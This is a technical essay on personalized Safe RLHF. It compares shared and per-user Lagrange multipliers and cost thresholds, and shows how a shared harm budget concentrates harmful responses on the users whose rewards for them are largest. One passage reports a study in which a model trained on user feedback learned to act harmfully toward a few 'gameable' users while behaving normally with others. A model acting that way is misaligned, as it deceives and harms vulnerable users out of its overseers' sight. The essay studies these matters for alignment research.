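# Shared and Per-User Lagrange Multipliers and Cost Thresholds in Personalized Safe RLHF

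## Safe RLHF and what changes when each user has a separate reward

Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF) trains a language model to give helpful responses while keeping their average harmfulness under a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Safe RLHF*. Training uses a learned reward, which measures how helpful a response is, and a learned cost, which measures how harmful it is. A number called the Lagrange multiplier sets how many points of reward one point of cost cancels. Training raises the multiplier when responses are too harmful on average and lowers it when they are safer than the limit requires.

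The original Safe RLHF method uses one reward for all users. Personalized training gives each user a separate reward, because people want different lengths, tones and levels of expertise from the same model. When the two are combined, all users could share one limit on harm and one multiplier, or each user could have their own. The choice affects which users receive the harmful responses that the limit still allows, and how much helpfulness each user gives up for safety. Most experiments on Safe RLHF use models without personalization, so much of the reasoning about personalized versions rests on derivations and small worked examples.

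### From comparisons to a reward

Ordinary RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of responses. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that outputs one number $r(x,y)$ per response, so that the numbers predict the picks. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links the two:

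$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula predicts that an annotator is equally likely to pick either of two responses with equal rewards, and that they pick the higher-scoring response 88% of the time if the rewards differ by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every reward changes no prediction, and the zero of a reward learned this way has no meaning. This doesn't matter for helpfulness, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to set a limit.

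The language model then trains to produce responses with high reward, under a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, and $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, the model before this training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ is from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The worked examples below use the problem's exact solution, which multiplies each response's probability under $\pi_0$ by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

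### A cost with a meaningful zero

Helpfulness and safety conflict on some prompts. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organized answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. An annotator who can give only one verdict has to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different annotators weigh them differently.

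Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Before ranking, the crowdworkers labelled each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

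The helpfulness rankings train the reward model in the usual way. The harm rankings train the cost model $c(x,y)$, in which the more harmful response counts as the winner of the pair. A Bradley-Terry fit alone would leave the zero of this score arbitrary, and for this reason the loss has a second part that uses the safety labels. Write $s = +1$ for an unsafe response and $s = -1$ for a safe one, and let $y_w$ be the more harmful of the two responses and $y_l$ the less harmful. The loss for one pair is

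$$-\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, c(x,y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, c(x,y_l)\big)$$

The two added terms in effect compare each response with an imaginary one that is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has cost zero. Unsafe responses should rank as more harmful than the imaginary one and so get positive costs, while safe responses should rank as less harmful and get negative costs.

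The cost model needs safety labels as well as harm rankings to separate safe from unsafe responses. In an ablation in the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) fitted harm scores from the rankings alone. These scores predicted 69.5% of the harm comparisons but only 55.4% of the safety labels, and the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no cut-off separated them. The full cost model classified 95.62% of responses correctly in the first round of training and about 85% in the two later rounds. Any threshold, whether for a population or for one person, depends on the labels to calibrate the scores.

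### From a limit on every response to a limit on the average

The constraint that Dai and colleagues wanted was strict: $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response the model might give. They replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the safety of all possible responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for the same step. The problem that Safe RLHF addresses is then

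$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

where $d$ is the cost threshold, or budget. (Dai and colleagues write the constraint as average cost plus $d$ at most zero, so their $d$ is the negative of this one.) The average form is weaker, since very safe responses can offset harmful ones; *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) makes the parallel point about fine-tuning, where an average limit can hold while safety degrades badly on some prompts.

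The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a contest between two quantities:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] - d\big)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the model trains on the combined score $r - \lambda c$. Training alternates between improving the model on that score and adjusting $\lambda$ based on how far a moving average of recent costs is above or below the threshold.

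One detail of the implementation matters once multipliers differ between people. Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost, then divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. Working their formulas through, the score that the model maximizes on each response is

$$\frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

Raising the multiplier thus puts more weight on harm and less on the reward. The reward keeps its full weight at $\lambda = 0$ and a fifth of it at $\lambda = 4$. If each user had a multiplier, a user with a high one would get safer responses that fit that user's tastes less well. This follows from the algebra. Dai and colleagues did not measure it, because they trained one model for everyone.

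### The evidence for Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model built on Meta's LLaMA, in three successive rounds. In each round they collected new judgments, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model with adversarial prompts and added the successful ones to the training set.

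Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In pairwise comparisons by human judges, the final model's Elo rating was higher than Alpaca-7B's by about 364 points for helpfulness and about 238 points for harmlessness. These 2023 results come from a small model and an evaluation set that the researchers assembled themselves, but they show that the scheme can reduce harm and raise helpfulness at once when the whole population has one reward.

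The thresholds in the three rounds were 0, −3 and −3, so from the second round on, the average response had to be well inside the safe region. The two −3 thresholds do not represent the same level of harm, because each applies to a newly trained cost model with its own scale.

Dai and colleagues tested whether an adjustable multiplier helps by comparing Safe RLHF with training on $r - \nu c$, with $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against those of Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still performed worse than Safe RLHF.

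If training solved the constrained problem exactly, the resulting model would also be optimal for a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier. On this reasoning, the advantage that Dai and colleagues measured came from finding a good weight between the ones they tested, or from varying the weight during training, and an ideal fixed weight could in principle have performed as well. The multiplier automates the search for that weight. The case for automation is much stronger with personalization, since a developer can try seven weights for one model but not for each of a million users.

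Later work has challenged parts of the method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the Lagrangian approach does not guarantee safety and the best achievable reward together, and it returns to a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the base model frozen and trades reward against cost during text generation. All three still use one reward and one threshold for the whole population.

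### When a multiplier is positive

At the solution of a constrained problem of this kind, the multiplier and the constraint obey a rule called complementary slackness:

$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d, \qquad \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big) = 0$$

The product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. If the average cost is below the threshold, the constraint has slack, the multiplier is zero, and harm is not penalized. If the multiplier is positive, the average cost equals the threshold, and the constraint "binds". *CAPO* (2026), which tunes the prompts of language-model agents under several constraints, uses the same rule with one multiplier per constraint. The rule holds at the end point of the optimization but may not hold partway through training.

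For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a harmful answer with cost +1 and a refusal with cost −1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one half, $\beta$ is 1, and the threshold is 0. User A's reward for the harmful answer is 2 points higher than for the refusal. Without a constraint, the trained model would give A the harmful answer 88% of the time, for an average cost of 0.76. To meet the threshold, that probability must fall to one half. The penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from the harmful answer's reward and adds $\lambda$ to the refusal's, so $\lambda = 1$ closes the 2-point gap.

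User B's reward is 1 point higher for the refusal than for the harmful answer. The unconstrained model gives B the harmful answer 27% of the time, with an average cost of −0.46. The constraint has slack, so B's multiplier is 0.

Both users have the same prompt, costs and threshold, so their multipliers of 1 and 0 differ only because their rewards do.

The multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable objective would rise if the threshold were loosened slightly, which economists call a shadow price. Raising A's threshold to 0.5 lowers A's multiplier to 0.45. At any threshold above 0.76, the multiplier is zero because A's unconstrained model already meets the constraint.

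### Giving each user a reward

Personalized-RLHF (P-RLHF) is one way to obtain separate rewards. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note that ordinary RLHF implicitly assumes every user has the same probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$. They prove that a reward model fitted under this assumption reproduces the share of votes each response received, so the majority's preferences are treated as everyone's.

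P-RLHF uses one language model for all users and puts a user embedding, a small block of learned numbers specific to each person, in front of the prompt. In one version, the embedding is a common part plus a personal offset. In another, it is a weighted mixture of a few shared patterns, which limits the number of parameters when there are many users. An unknown user who supplies no description gets only the common embedding. Li and colleagues suggest that the common part captures what users share, such as factuality and safety.

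They train the model with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward $r_u$ of user $u$ is therefore implicit. Up to a term that does not depend on the response, it equals

$$r_u(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Safe RLHF needs a reward that can score newly generated responses, so combining the two methods would require either computing $r_u$ from this ratio or training an explicit reward model that takes the user as an input.

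In one experiment, Li and colleagues simulated ten annotators, seven of whom always chose the longer of two summaries and three of whom always chose the shorter. The personalized model wrote long summaries for the seven and returned empty responses to the three. Empty responses are optimal under the Bradley-Terry model, because always choosing the shorter text implies an infinite reward gap between the shorter and the longer. No finite multiplier could outweigh that gap if the favoured response were harmful. Real users are less consistent and real reward models output finite numbers, but more consistent choices still tend to produce larger reward gaps, so a given multiplier has less effect.

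GPT-4o compared the personalized responses with those of ordinary DPO on 76 samples from 20 users in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. It judged the personalized responses at least as good in 62% to 66% of cases, depending on the version. The test measured how well responses fit users' preferences, and the training had no separate score for harm.

Leaving safety to the personal reward looks risky. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight personalization methods in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, including a reward model that follows the approach of Li and colleagues, and found declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning benchmarks. They tested how reward models score responses, which is only indirect evidence of what a language model trained on those scores would write. The result is still a good reason to score harm separately, with a score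 that does not vary with taste. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for the same division on principle, with personal preferences limited by universal safety constraints.

Other methods represent the user differently. For instance, *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses learned summaries. The questions about thresholds and multipliers are the same for any method that yields a reward $r_u$.

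### What Safe RLHF held in common

Replacing $r$ with $r_u$ exposes three other things that all users shared in the original method.

One thing that changes is the distribution of prompts. Safe RLHF averages cost over a prompt set that the researchers mixed by hand. In the first round, about two thirds of the prompts were safety-related ones that the model still handled badly; by the third round, these made up about a sixth. Real users each bring their own mix of prompts. Someone who asks about gardening may have a very low average cost regardless of training, while a nurse who asks about overdoses may be close to the limit. A user's average cost therefore depends on their prompts as well as on the model's responses.

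Safe RLHF also uses a single cost threshold, because it constrains only one average cost over the whole population. Once each user has a separate average, a developer must decide whether the same threshold should apply to everyone.

Safe RLHF uses one multiplier because it has one constraint. The multiplier is the number of reward points that one point of cost cancels, and with a single reward model those points are on the same scale for every user. Separate reward models may use different scales, so the same multiplier can penalize cost heavily for one user and lightly for another.

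The arrangements below use one cost model for all users, so a response to a given prompt counts as equally harmful whoever receives it. Cost could instead depend on the user. *SafeCRS* (2026), which concerns conversational systems that recommend films and games, scores risk by each user's traits and treats safety as a per-user constraint.

### Four ways to set the limits

Let $C_u$ be the average cost of the responses to user $u$'s prompts, and suppose that $N$ users count equally. The Lagrangian method assigns one multiplier to each constraint, so the choice of what to limit determines the number of multipliers.

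| Arrangement | Constraints | Weight on cost for user $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_u C_u \le d$ | $\lambda$ |
| Common threshold, separate multipliers | $C_u \le d$ for every user | $\lambda_u$ |
| Personal thresholds and multipliers | $C_u \le d_u$ for every user | $\lambda_u$ |
| Population limit plus individual limits | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_u C_u \le d$, and $C_u \le d_u$ for every user | $\lambda + \lambda_u$ |

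The shared budget is the direct extension of Safe RLHF. Its multiplier is positive only when the population's average cost reaches the limit, and no individual user's average cost is capped. A common threshold holds every user to the same limit, and complementary slackness applies to each user separately, as it did for A and B. Personal thresholds also allow a stricter or looser limit for some users.

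When a population limit $d$ applies alongside individual limits, each user's cost is weighted by $\lambda + \lambda_u$, where $\lambda$ is shared by all users and $\lambda_u$ can be positive only for users at their own limit. The population limit has an effect only if the individual limits average more than $d$. Otherwise, meeting the individual limits guarantees that the population limit is met, and $\lambda$ can be zero.

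If each user had a separate model, the arrangements with only individual constraints would split into $N$ independent Safe RLHF problems. A design like P-RLHF does not split this way because all users share one network, so a training step that lowers the cost for one user also changes the responses that others receive.

Versions of these schemes exist outside language models. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity* (2024) gives each of several agents its own constraint and multiplier while all pursue a joint objective. Each agent updates its multiplier from its own experience because it cannot observe the others' costs. *Large scale multi-objective optimization* (Basu, Saha and Chatterjee, 2016) combines shared and per-user multipliers for recommendations at LinkedIn, with one multiplier for a limit on complaints across all users and another for each user's cap on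 messages. A user's multiplier is positive exactly when that user reaches the cap. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) does something similar for teams of robots that carry a shared payload. It gives each robot's own limits, such as those on obstacles, separate budgets and multipliers so that the team's constraint cannot displace them.

No published experiment appears to compare shared with per-user multipliers in a language model trained on personalized rewards. The nearest work is again in recommender systems. In *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations*, Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi (2022) computed the best multipliers for a sample of users and trained a model to predict them for everyone else.

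## One budget for all users: how a shared multiplier divides the permitted harm

If a developer limits only the average cost over all users, the limit fixes the total harm the trained model may do, and the optimization determines how that harm is divided among users. The division has an exact formula and depends heavily on the size of each user's reward, which comparison data measure poorly.

### Solving the population problem

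Give each user $u$ a weight $w_u$, such as $1/N$, with the weights adding up to one. Let $\pi_u$ be the model's distribution over responses for that user. The problem is

$$\max_{\{\pi_u\}}\; \sum_u w_u\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[r_u] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u\|\pi_0)\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_u w_u\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[c] \le d$$

and its Lagrangian, after collecting each user's terms, is

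$$\sum_u w_u\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[r_u - \lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u\|\pi_0)\Big) + \lambda d$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, no term involves more than one user, so each user's best policy maximizes that user's bracket. The weight $w_u$ multiplies the whole bracket, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

Take one prompt $x$ and define a candidate policy by tilting the reference policy towards responses with a high penalized reward:

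$$\pi_u^\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{(r_u(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}}{Z_u(x)}, \qquad Z_u(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r_u(x,y')-\lambda c(x,y'))/\beta}$$

Substituting this definition shows that every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u-\lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \beta\log Z_u(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_u^\lambda)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the other term is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi_u^\lambda$ and positive otherwise, so the Gibbs distribution $\pi_u^\lambda$ is the unique best policy. The reward $r_u$ differs between users, while $c$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for everyone.

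*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) derive the same form for problems with one reward to maximize. Both papers also prove that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same solution, provided that some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin. A model that refused everything would normally do so.

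That leaves $\lambda$ itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves for a single reward that the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, because its slope is minus the average variance of the cost divided by $\beta$. The proof carries over to many users if one treats the user as part of the prompt. A developer can therefore raise $\lambda$ from zero until the population's average cost falls to $d$, and has only one number to find however many users there are. (Huang and colleagues find it from stored scores before training the language model.)

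The single $\lambda$ depends on two conditions. First, each user must have the same weight in the reward average as in the cost average. If users instead count equally in the reward but in proportion to their traffic $q_u$ in the cost, the same derivation gives user $u$ an effective multiplier of $\lambda q_u/w_u$, so a user with twice the average traffic has twice the average multiplier. Second, the model must be able to give each user any distribution, which a network with user embeddings can only approximate.

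### A worked example

Suppose every response is either harmful, with cost 1, or harmless, with cost 0, so a user's average cost is their share of harmful responses. The reference policy gives harmful responses 10% of the time, $\beta$ is 1 and the threshold $d$ is 0.10. Two new users, A and B, are weighted equally. User A's reward is 1 point higher for a harmful response than for a harmless one, and user B's is 3 points higher.

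Write $g_u$ for this gain and $p_u$ for the user's share of harmful responses. The reference odds of a harmful response are 1 to 9, so the Gibbs form becomes

$$\frac{p_u}{1-p_u} = \frac{1}{9}\,e^{g_u-\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the harm rates without a penalty. For the shared budget, $\lambda$ must bring the average of $p_A$ and $p_B$ down to 10%. For separate constraints, $\lambda_u$ must bring each rate to 10%, so it must cancel the gain exactly. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation with B's reward doubled, which makes B's gain 6.

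| B's gain | Arrangement | Multiplier | A's harm rate | B's harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No penalty | 0 | 23.2% | 69.1% |
| 3 | Shared budget | 2.37 | 2.7% | 17.3% |
| 3 | Separate constraints | 1 for A, 3 for B | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | No penalty | 0 | 23.2% | 97.8% |
| 6 | Shared budget | 5.20 | 0.2% | 19.8% |
| 6 | Separate constraints | 1 for A, 6 for B | 10% | 10% |

Under the shared budget, B receives more than six times as many harmful responses as A. If both users start at 10%, allowing A slightly more harm adds 1 point to the objective per unit of harm, while allowing B slightly more adds 3. These two rates are the separate multipliers. Moving harm from A to B therefore raises the total until the rates meet at 2.37. This common rate is the shared multiplier $\lambda$, so every user's last unit of harm adds exactly $\lambda$ points to that user's reward.

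The trade raises the average objective from 0.20 to 0.24, counting a harmless response as zero reward and including the KL penalty. B's objective rises from 0.30 to 0.49, while A's falls from 0.10 to about −0.01. The untrained reference policy would have given A 0.10, so by the objective that training maximizes, A would have been better off without training.

B's odds are $e^{g_B-g_A}$ times A's, here about 7.4, regardless of $\lambda$ and $d$. A stricter budget therefore lowers both users' rates without changing this ratio. For other values of $\beta$, the exponent is $(g_B-g_A)/\beta$, so a weaker KL penalty concentrates the harm further on B. Halving $\beta$ in the original example gives A a rate of 0.4% and B a rate of 19.6%.

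Doubling B's reward cuts A's harm rate from 2.7% to 0.2%, although A's prompts, feedback and reward have not changed. B's rate barely rises, because B was already using nearly all of the budget. The harm rates also depend on the mix of users. If 80% of users resembled B (with the original gain of 3) and 20% resembled A, the shared multiplier would be 2.79, and the harm rates would be 1.8% for A and 12.0% for B.

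In the original Safe RLHF implementation, Dai and colleagues divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so one user's tastes would also affect other users' harmless responses. Solving the example with their formula gives a milder split, of 4.9% for A and 15.1% for B. Doubling B's reward changes the split to 3.1% and 16.9% and raises $\lambda$ from 2.24 to 4.37, which reduces the weight on A's reward by about 40% on every prompt, including prompts about gardening. The plain Gibbs form would not have this effect on harmless responses, because the cost of equally harmless responses cancels out of the formula.

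The results above follow from algebra. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on user feedback. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful behaviour, the model learned to act harmfully towards them and normally towards everyone else. The experiment had no shared harm budget, but it shows that a model can learn to target harmful behaviour at the few users who reward it, using only cues in the conversation.

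### What a point of reward measures

One argument for market prices is that everyone pays in the same currency. That argument doesn't apply to $\lambda$, because a point of A's reward need not mean the same as a point of B's.

Bradley-Terry scores come from how often users choose one response over another. A gain of 1 predicts that the user picks the harmful response over the harmless one 73% of the time, a gain of 3 predicts 95.3%, and a gain of 6 predicts 99.8%. So doubling B's reward in the example means that B picks the harmless response once in about 400 comparisons instead of once in 21. This small change in B's choices cut A's harm rate by more than 90%.

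The Bradley-Terry formula is a random utility model, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. Each response has a fixed value to the person, the person's perception adds random noise (with a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after Gumbel), and the person picks whichever response looks better at that moment. The formula assumes the same amount of noise for everyone. Suppose that in fact user $u$ assigns a response the value $v_u$ and has noise of scale $s_u$. The choice probabilities then depend only on differences in $v_u/s_u$, so the fitted reward is

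$$r_u = \frac{v_u}{s_u}$$

up to a constant. A might value the harmful response at 3 with a noise scale of 3, and B might value it at 3 with a noise scale of 1. They want it equally, but their fitted gains are 1 and 3, and the shared budget gives B 17.3% and A 2.7%.

More comparisons of the same kind do not separate the scale of a person's rewards from the noise in their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes models with a separate precision coefficient for each person and notes that identifying the coefficient requires a known reward for calibration. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that, in a model with normally distributed noise, multiplying all rewards and noise levels by the same number changes no choice probability. Because Bradley-Terry fixes the noise, it can represent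 less consistent choices only by moving the rewards closer together.

People's consistency varies a great deal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar prompts or exchanges. The median annotator in the PRISM conversation dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, for 56% of such pairs. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so a developer could not correct for it from a user's profile.

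Ghafouri and colleagues also found that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. If this pattern extends to preferences between responses, many of the people with large reward scales would have large negative gains from harmful responses. The budget would then go to the smaller group of consistent people who like harmful responses. Nobody has tested this, and rating how harmful a prompt is differs from choosing between two responses.

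The amount of data also affects the scale. Someone who picks the harmful response every time has an infinite fitted gain, as do the simulated annotators of Li and colleagues. A common remedy adds half a pick to each side before fitting, which gives a gain of 3.0 for 10 harmful picks out of 10 and 5.3 for 100 out of 100. Two users with identical and perfectly firm tastes would therefore receive different shares of the budget because one had answered more questions.

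How consistently people prefer one response to another is an unreliable guide to how much the difference matters, even when that consistency is measured perfectly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare removing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose the improved version nearly every time in both cases, so Bradley-Terry gives the two improvements about the same score.

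Still, a firm choice is some evidence of a strong interest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) take this view in *The Sign Estimator*, and show that ordinary RLHF, with one reward for everyone, errs in the opposite direction by giving firm preferences too little weight. Under simplifying assumptions, the single fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of the users' rewards, where each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. People who always choose the same way have no variance, so they have no influence. In one example, 70% of users slightly prefer one option and 30% prefer the other by an arbitrarily large margin, yet the fitted reward always favours the majority's option. Personal rewards would give that 30% their full weight, but if the option they firmly preferred was harmful, a shared budget would also give them most of the harm.

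### Putting users on a common scale

Economists have long debated when one person's gain can be compared with another's. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) call utility functions comparable if some change to the outcome, such as an extra amount of a good, adds the same number to everyone's utility. That change serves as a shared unit of measurement. When several units qualify, the ranking of outcomes for society can depend on which one is used, and choosing among them takes an economic or moral argument. Caradonna and Raines show that, for people who maximize expected utility, three well-known ways of combining utilities differ only in the unit: adding them, adding them after rescaling each person's to a common range (relative utilitarianism), and multiplying them (Nash welfare).

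A Bradley-Terry score is measured in units of the noise in that person's own choices. A developer who adds up these scores under one multiplier is using that unit, probably without meaning to.

The division of harm does not depend on where a reward's zero is set, which is arbitrary and, as Latham and Moharrami point out, can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Gibbs form by the same factor, which cancels.

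Rescaling each user's reward before training is the obvious fix. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does something similar for allocating donor hearts. It represents each stakeholder's preferences as weights on the features of an outcome, scales each set of weights to length one and averages the sets across stakeholders. The method requires a common normalization, but weights that sum to one would also work.

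The choice of normalization can reverse which user receives more of the harm. Suppose a developer divides each user's reward by its range, the difference between the user's highest and lowest rewards over all prompts. If the harmful response accounts for A's whole range, A's gain stays at 1. If B also has strong tastes about style and B's range is 6, B's gain falls from 3 to 0.5. With $\beta$ still at 1, the shared budget now gives A 12.2% and B 7.8%. B wants the harmful response as much as before but receives it less than half as often, because B also cares about style. Dividing by the standard deviation instead is less sensitive to extreme responses, but the result still depends on which prompts the developer includes.

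Better measurement might help more than rescaling. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay for one response over another, collecting over 25,000 judgments. Each judgment took roughly 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons alone, so people can report the strength of a preference as well as its direction. But Whitfill and Slocum then divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, which suits their purpose of learning a single developer's preferences. For a shared harm budget, this would erase the differences in preference strength between people, and leaving the amounts in dollars would favour users with more money.

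Fang and colleagues instead add labels for whether a response exceeds a low quality mark and whether it exceeds a high one, and prove that two such marks are enough to separate reward from noise. To compare users this way, a developer would need the marks to mean the same thing to each user. They took their marks from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so their experiments do not test whether people would agree on them.

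### Users who exaggerate

Under a shared budget, users get more harmful responses by appearing to want them more than they do. Suppose A makes ten comparisons and answers honestly, choosing the harmful response seven times. With the half-pick correction, A's fitted gain is 0.76. If A chooses the harmful response all ten times, the fitted gain is 3.0, about the same as B's. The shared multiplier then rises to about 3, and both users get 10% harmful responses. A's rate is almost four times the 2.7% that a gain of 1 would bring, and B's rate falls. A can do this by choosing consistently, without stating a false number.

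With separate constraints, the same behaviour achieves nothing as long as both constraints bind, because A's multiplier rises with A's apparent gain and keeps the harm rate at 10%.

Research on strategic feedback has mostly considered a single model trained for everybody. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, note that users of online rating systems may give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one dishonest labeler can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction, the labeler overstates a preference about a feature that no one, including the labeler, cares about. Personal rewards remove most of this influence because each user's feedback shapes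 only their own responses. A shared budget restores some of it because everyone's reward helps determine $\lambda$.

The known remedies are poorly suited to a consumer product. In Park and colleagues' scheme, labelers report probabilities over possible answers and make a payment that depends on the report, set so that honesty is the best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues observe that payments are often impractical. They also prove that, with $k$ labelers, any payment-free method that fully removes the incentive to lie can, in the worst case, achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible total reward. Their own method takes the median of the labelers' reward parameters, which makes one person's exaggeration nearly useless under extra assumptions about which policies are available. In personalized training, this method would replace the personal rewards with a common one.

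Normalizing rewards only partly helps. Multiplying every reward by ten no longer has any effect, but A can still pretend to be indifferent between harmless responses, so that the harmful response accounts for more of A's reward range. The drawback for A is that the harmless responses A receives then stop reflecting A's real tastes.

Users may rarely exaggerate on purpose, since few would know that a harm budget exists. The arithmetic is the same for a user who answers every comparison the same way without meaning to exaggerate.

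### The case for sharing and the case against

The main argument for a shared budget is that no other division of the same total harm achieves a higher total objective. In the example, the total is one sixth lower with separate constraints than with the shared budget. If B is a novelist working on a violent thriller and A wants help with recipes, giving both the same allowance leaves some of A's unused and makes B's too small. The argument assumes that reward points are comparable between users, and it weakens to the extent that they are not.

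A shared multiplier can also be estimated more precisely, because it can draw on everyone's data. If 1,000 users each supply 20 independent responses and 10% of all the responses are harmful, the standard error of the pooled harm rate is about 0.2 percentage points. A new user needs their own reward but not their own multiplier, because the shared one applies from their first response. The developer still has to recompute $\lambda$ when the population changes, as the example with 80% B-like users shows.

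With a shared multiplier, the constraint can hold even if some users receive only harmful responses. A 2% budget allows 1% of users to receive them every time and leaves another 1% of harm for everyone else. The Gibbs form comes close to this outcome if the differences in reward are large enough. For example, with the same 10% reference rate and $\beta = 1$, if 99% of users have a gain of 1 and the other 1% have a gain of 10.2, the multiplier that meets the 2% limit is about 3.4. The large group then gets harmful responses 1% of the time and the small group 99% of the time.

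A gain of 10.2 implies that the user picks the harmless response about once in 27,000 comparisons. No user supplies enough data to establish that rate, so a gain this large would have to come from the reward model's extrapolation or from a user who never happened to pick the harmless response. This makes the extreme case less likely with a well-regularized reward model, but harder to detect when it occurs. Safe RLHF's signed costs make the extreme case easier to reach, because with a threshold of 0, one user with an average cost of +9 balances nine users at −1. Latham and Moharrami state that the guarantee for this kind of constraint covers an expectation over prompts, not particular prompts or responses. With a shared budget, it does not cover particular users either. Limiting each user's average cost as well as the population's would restore some protection for individual users.

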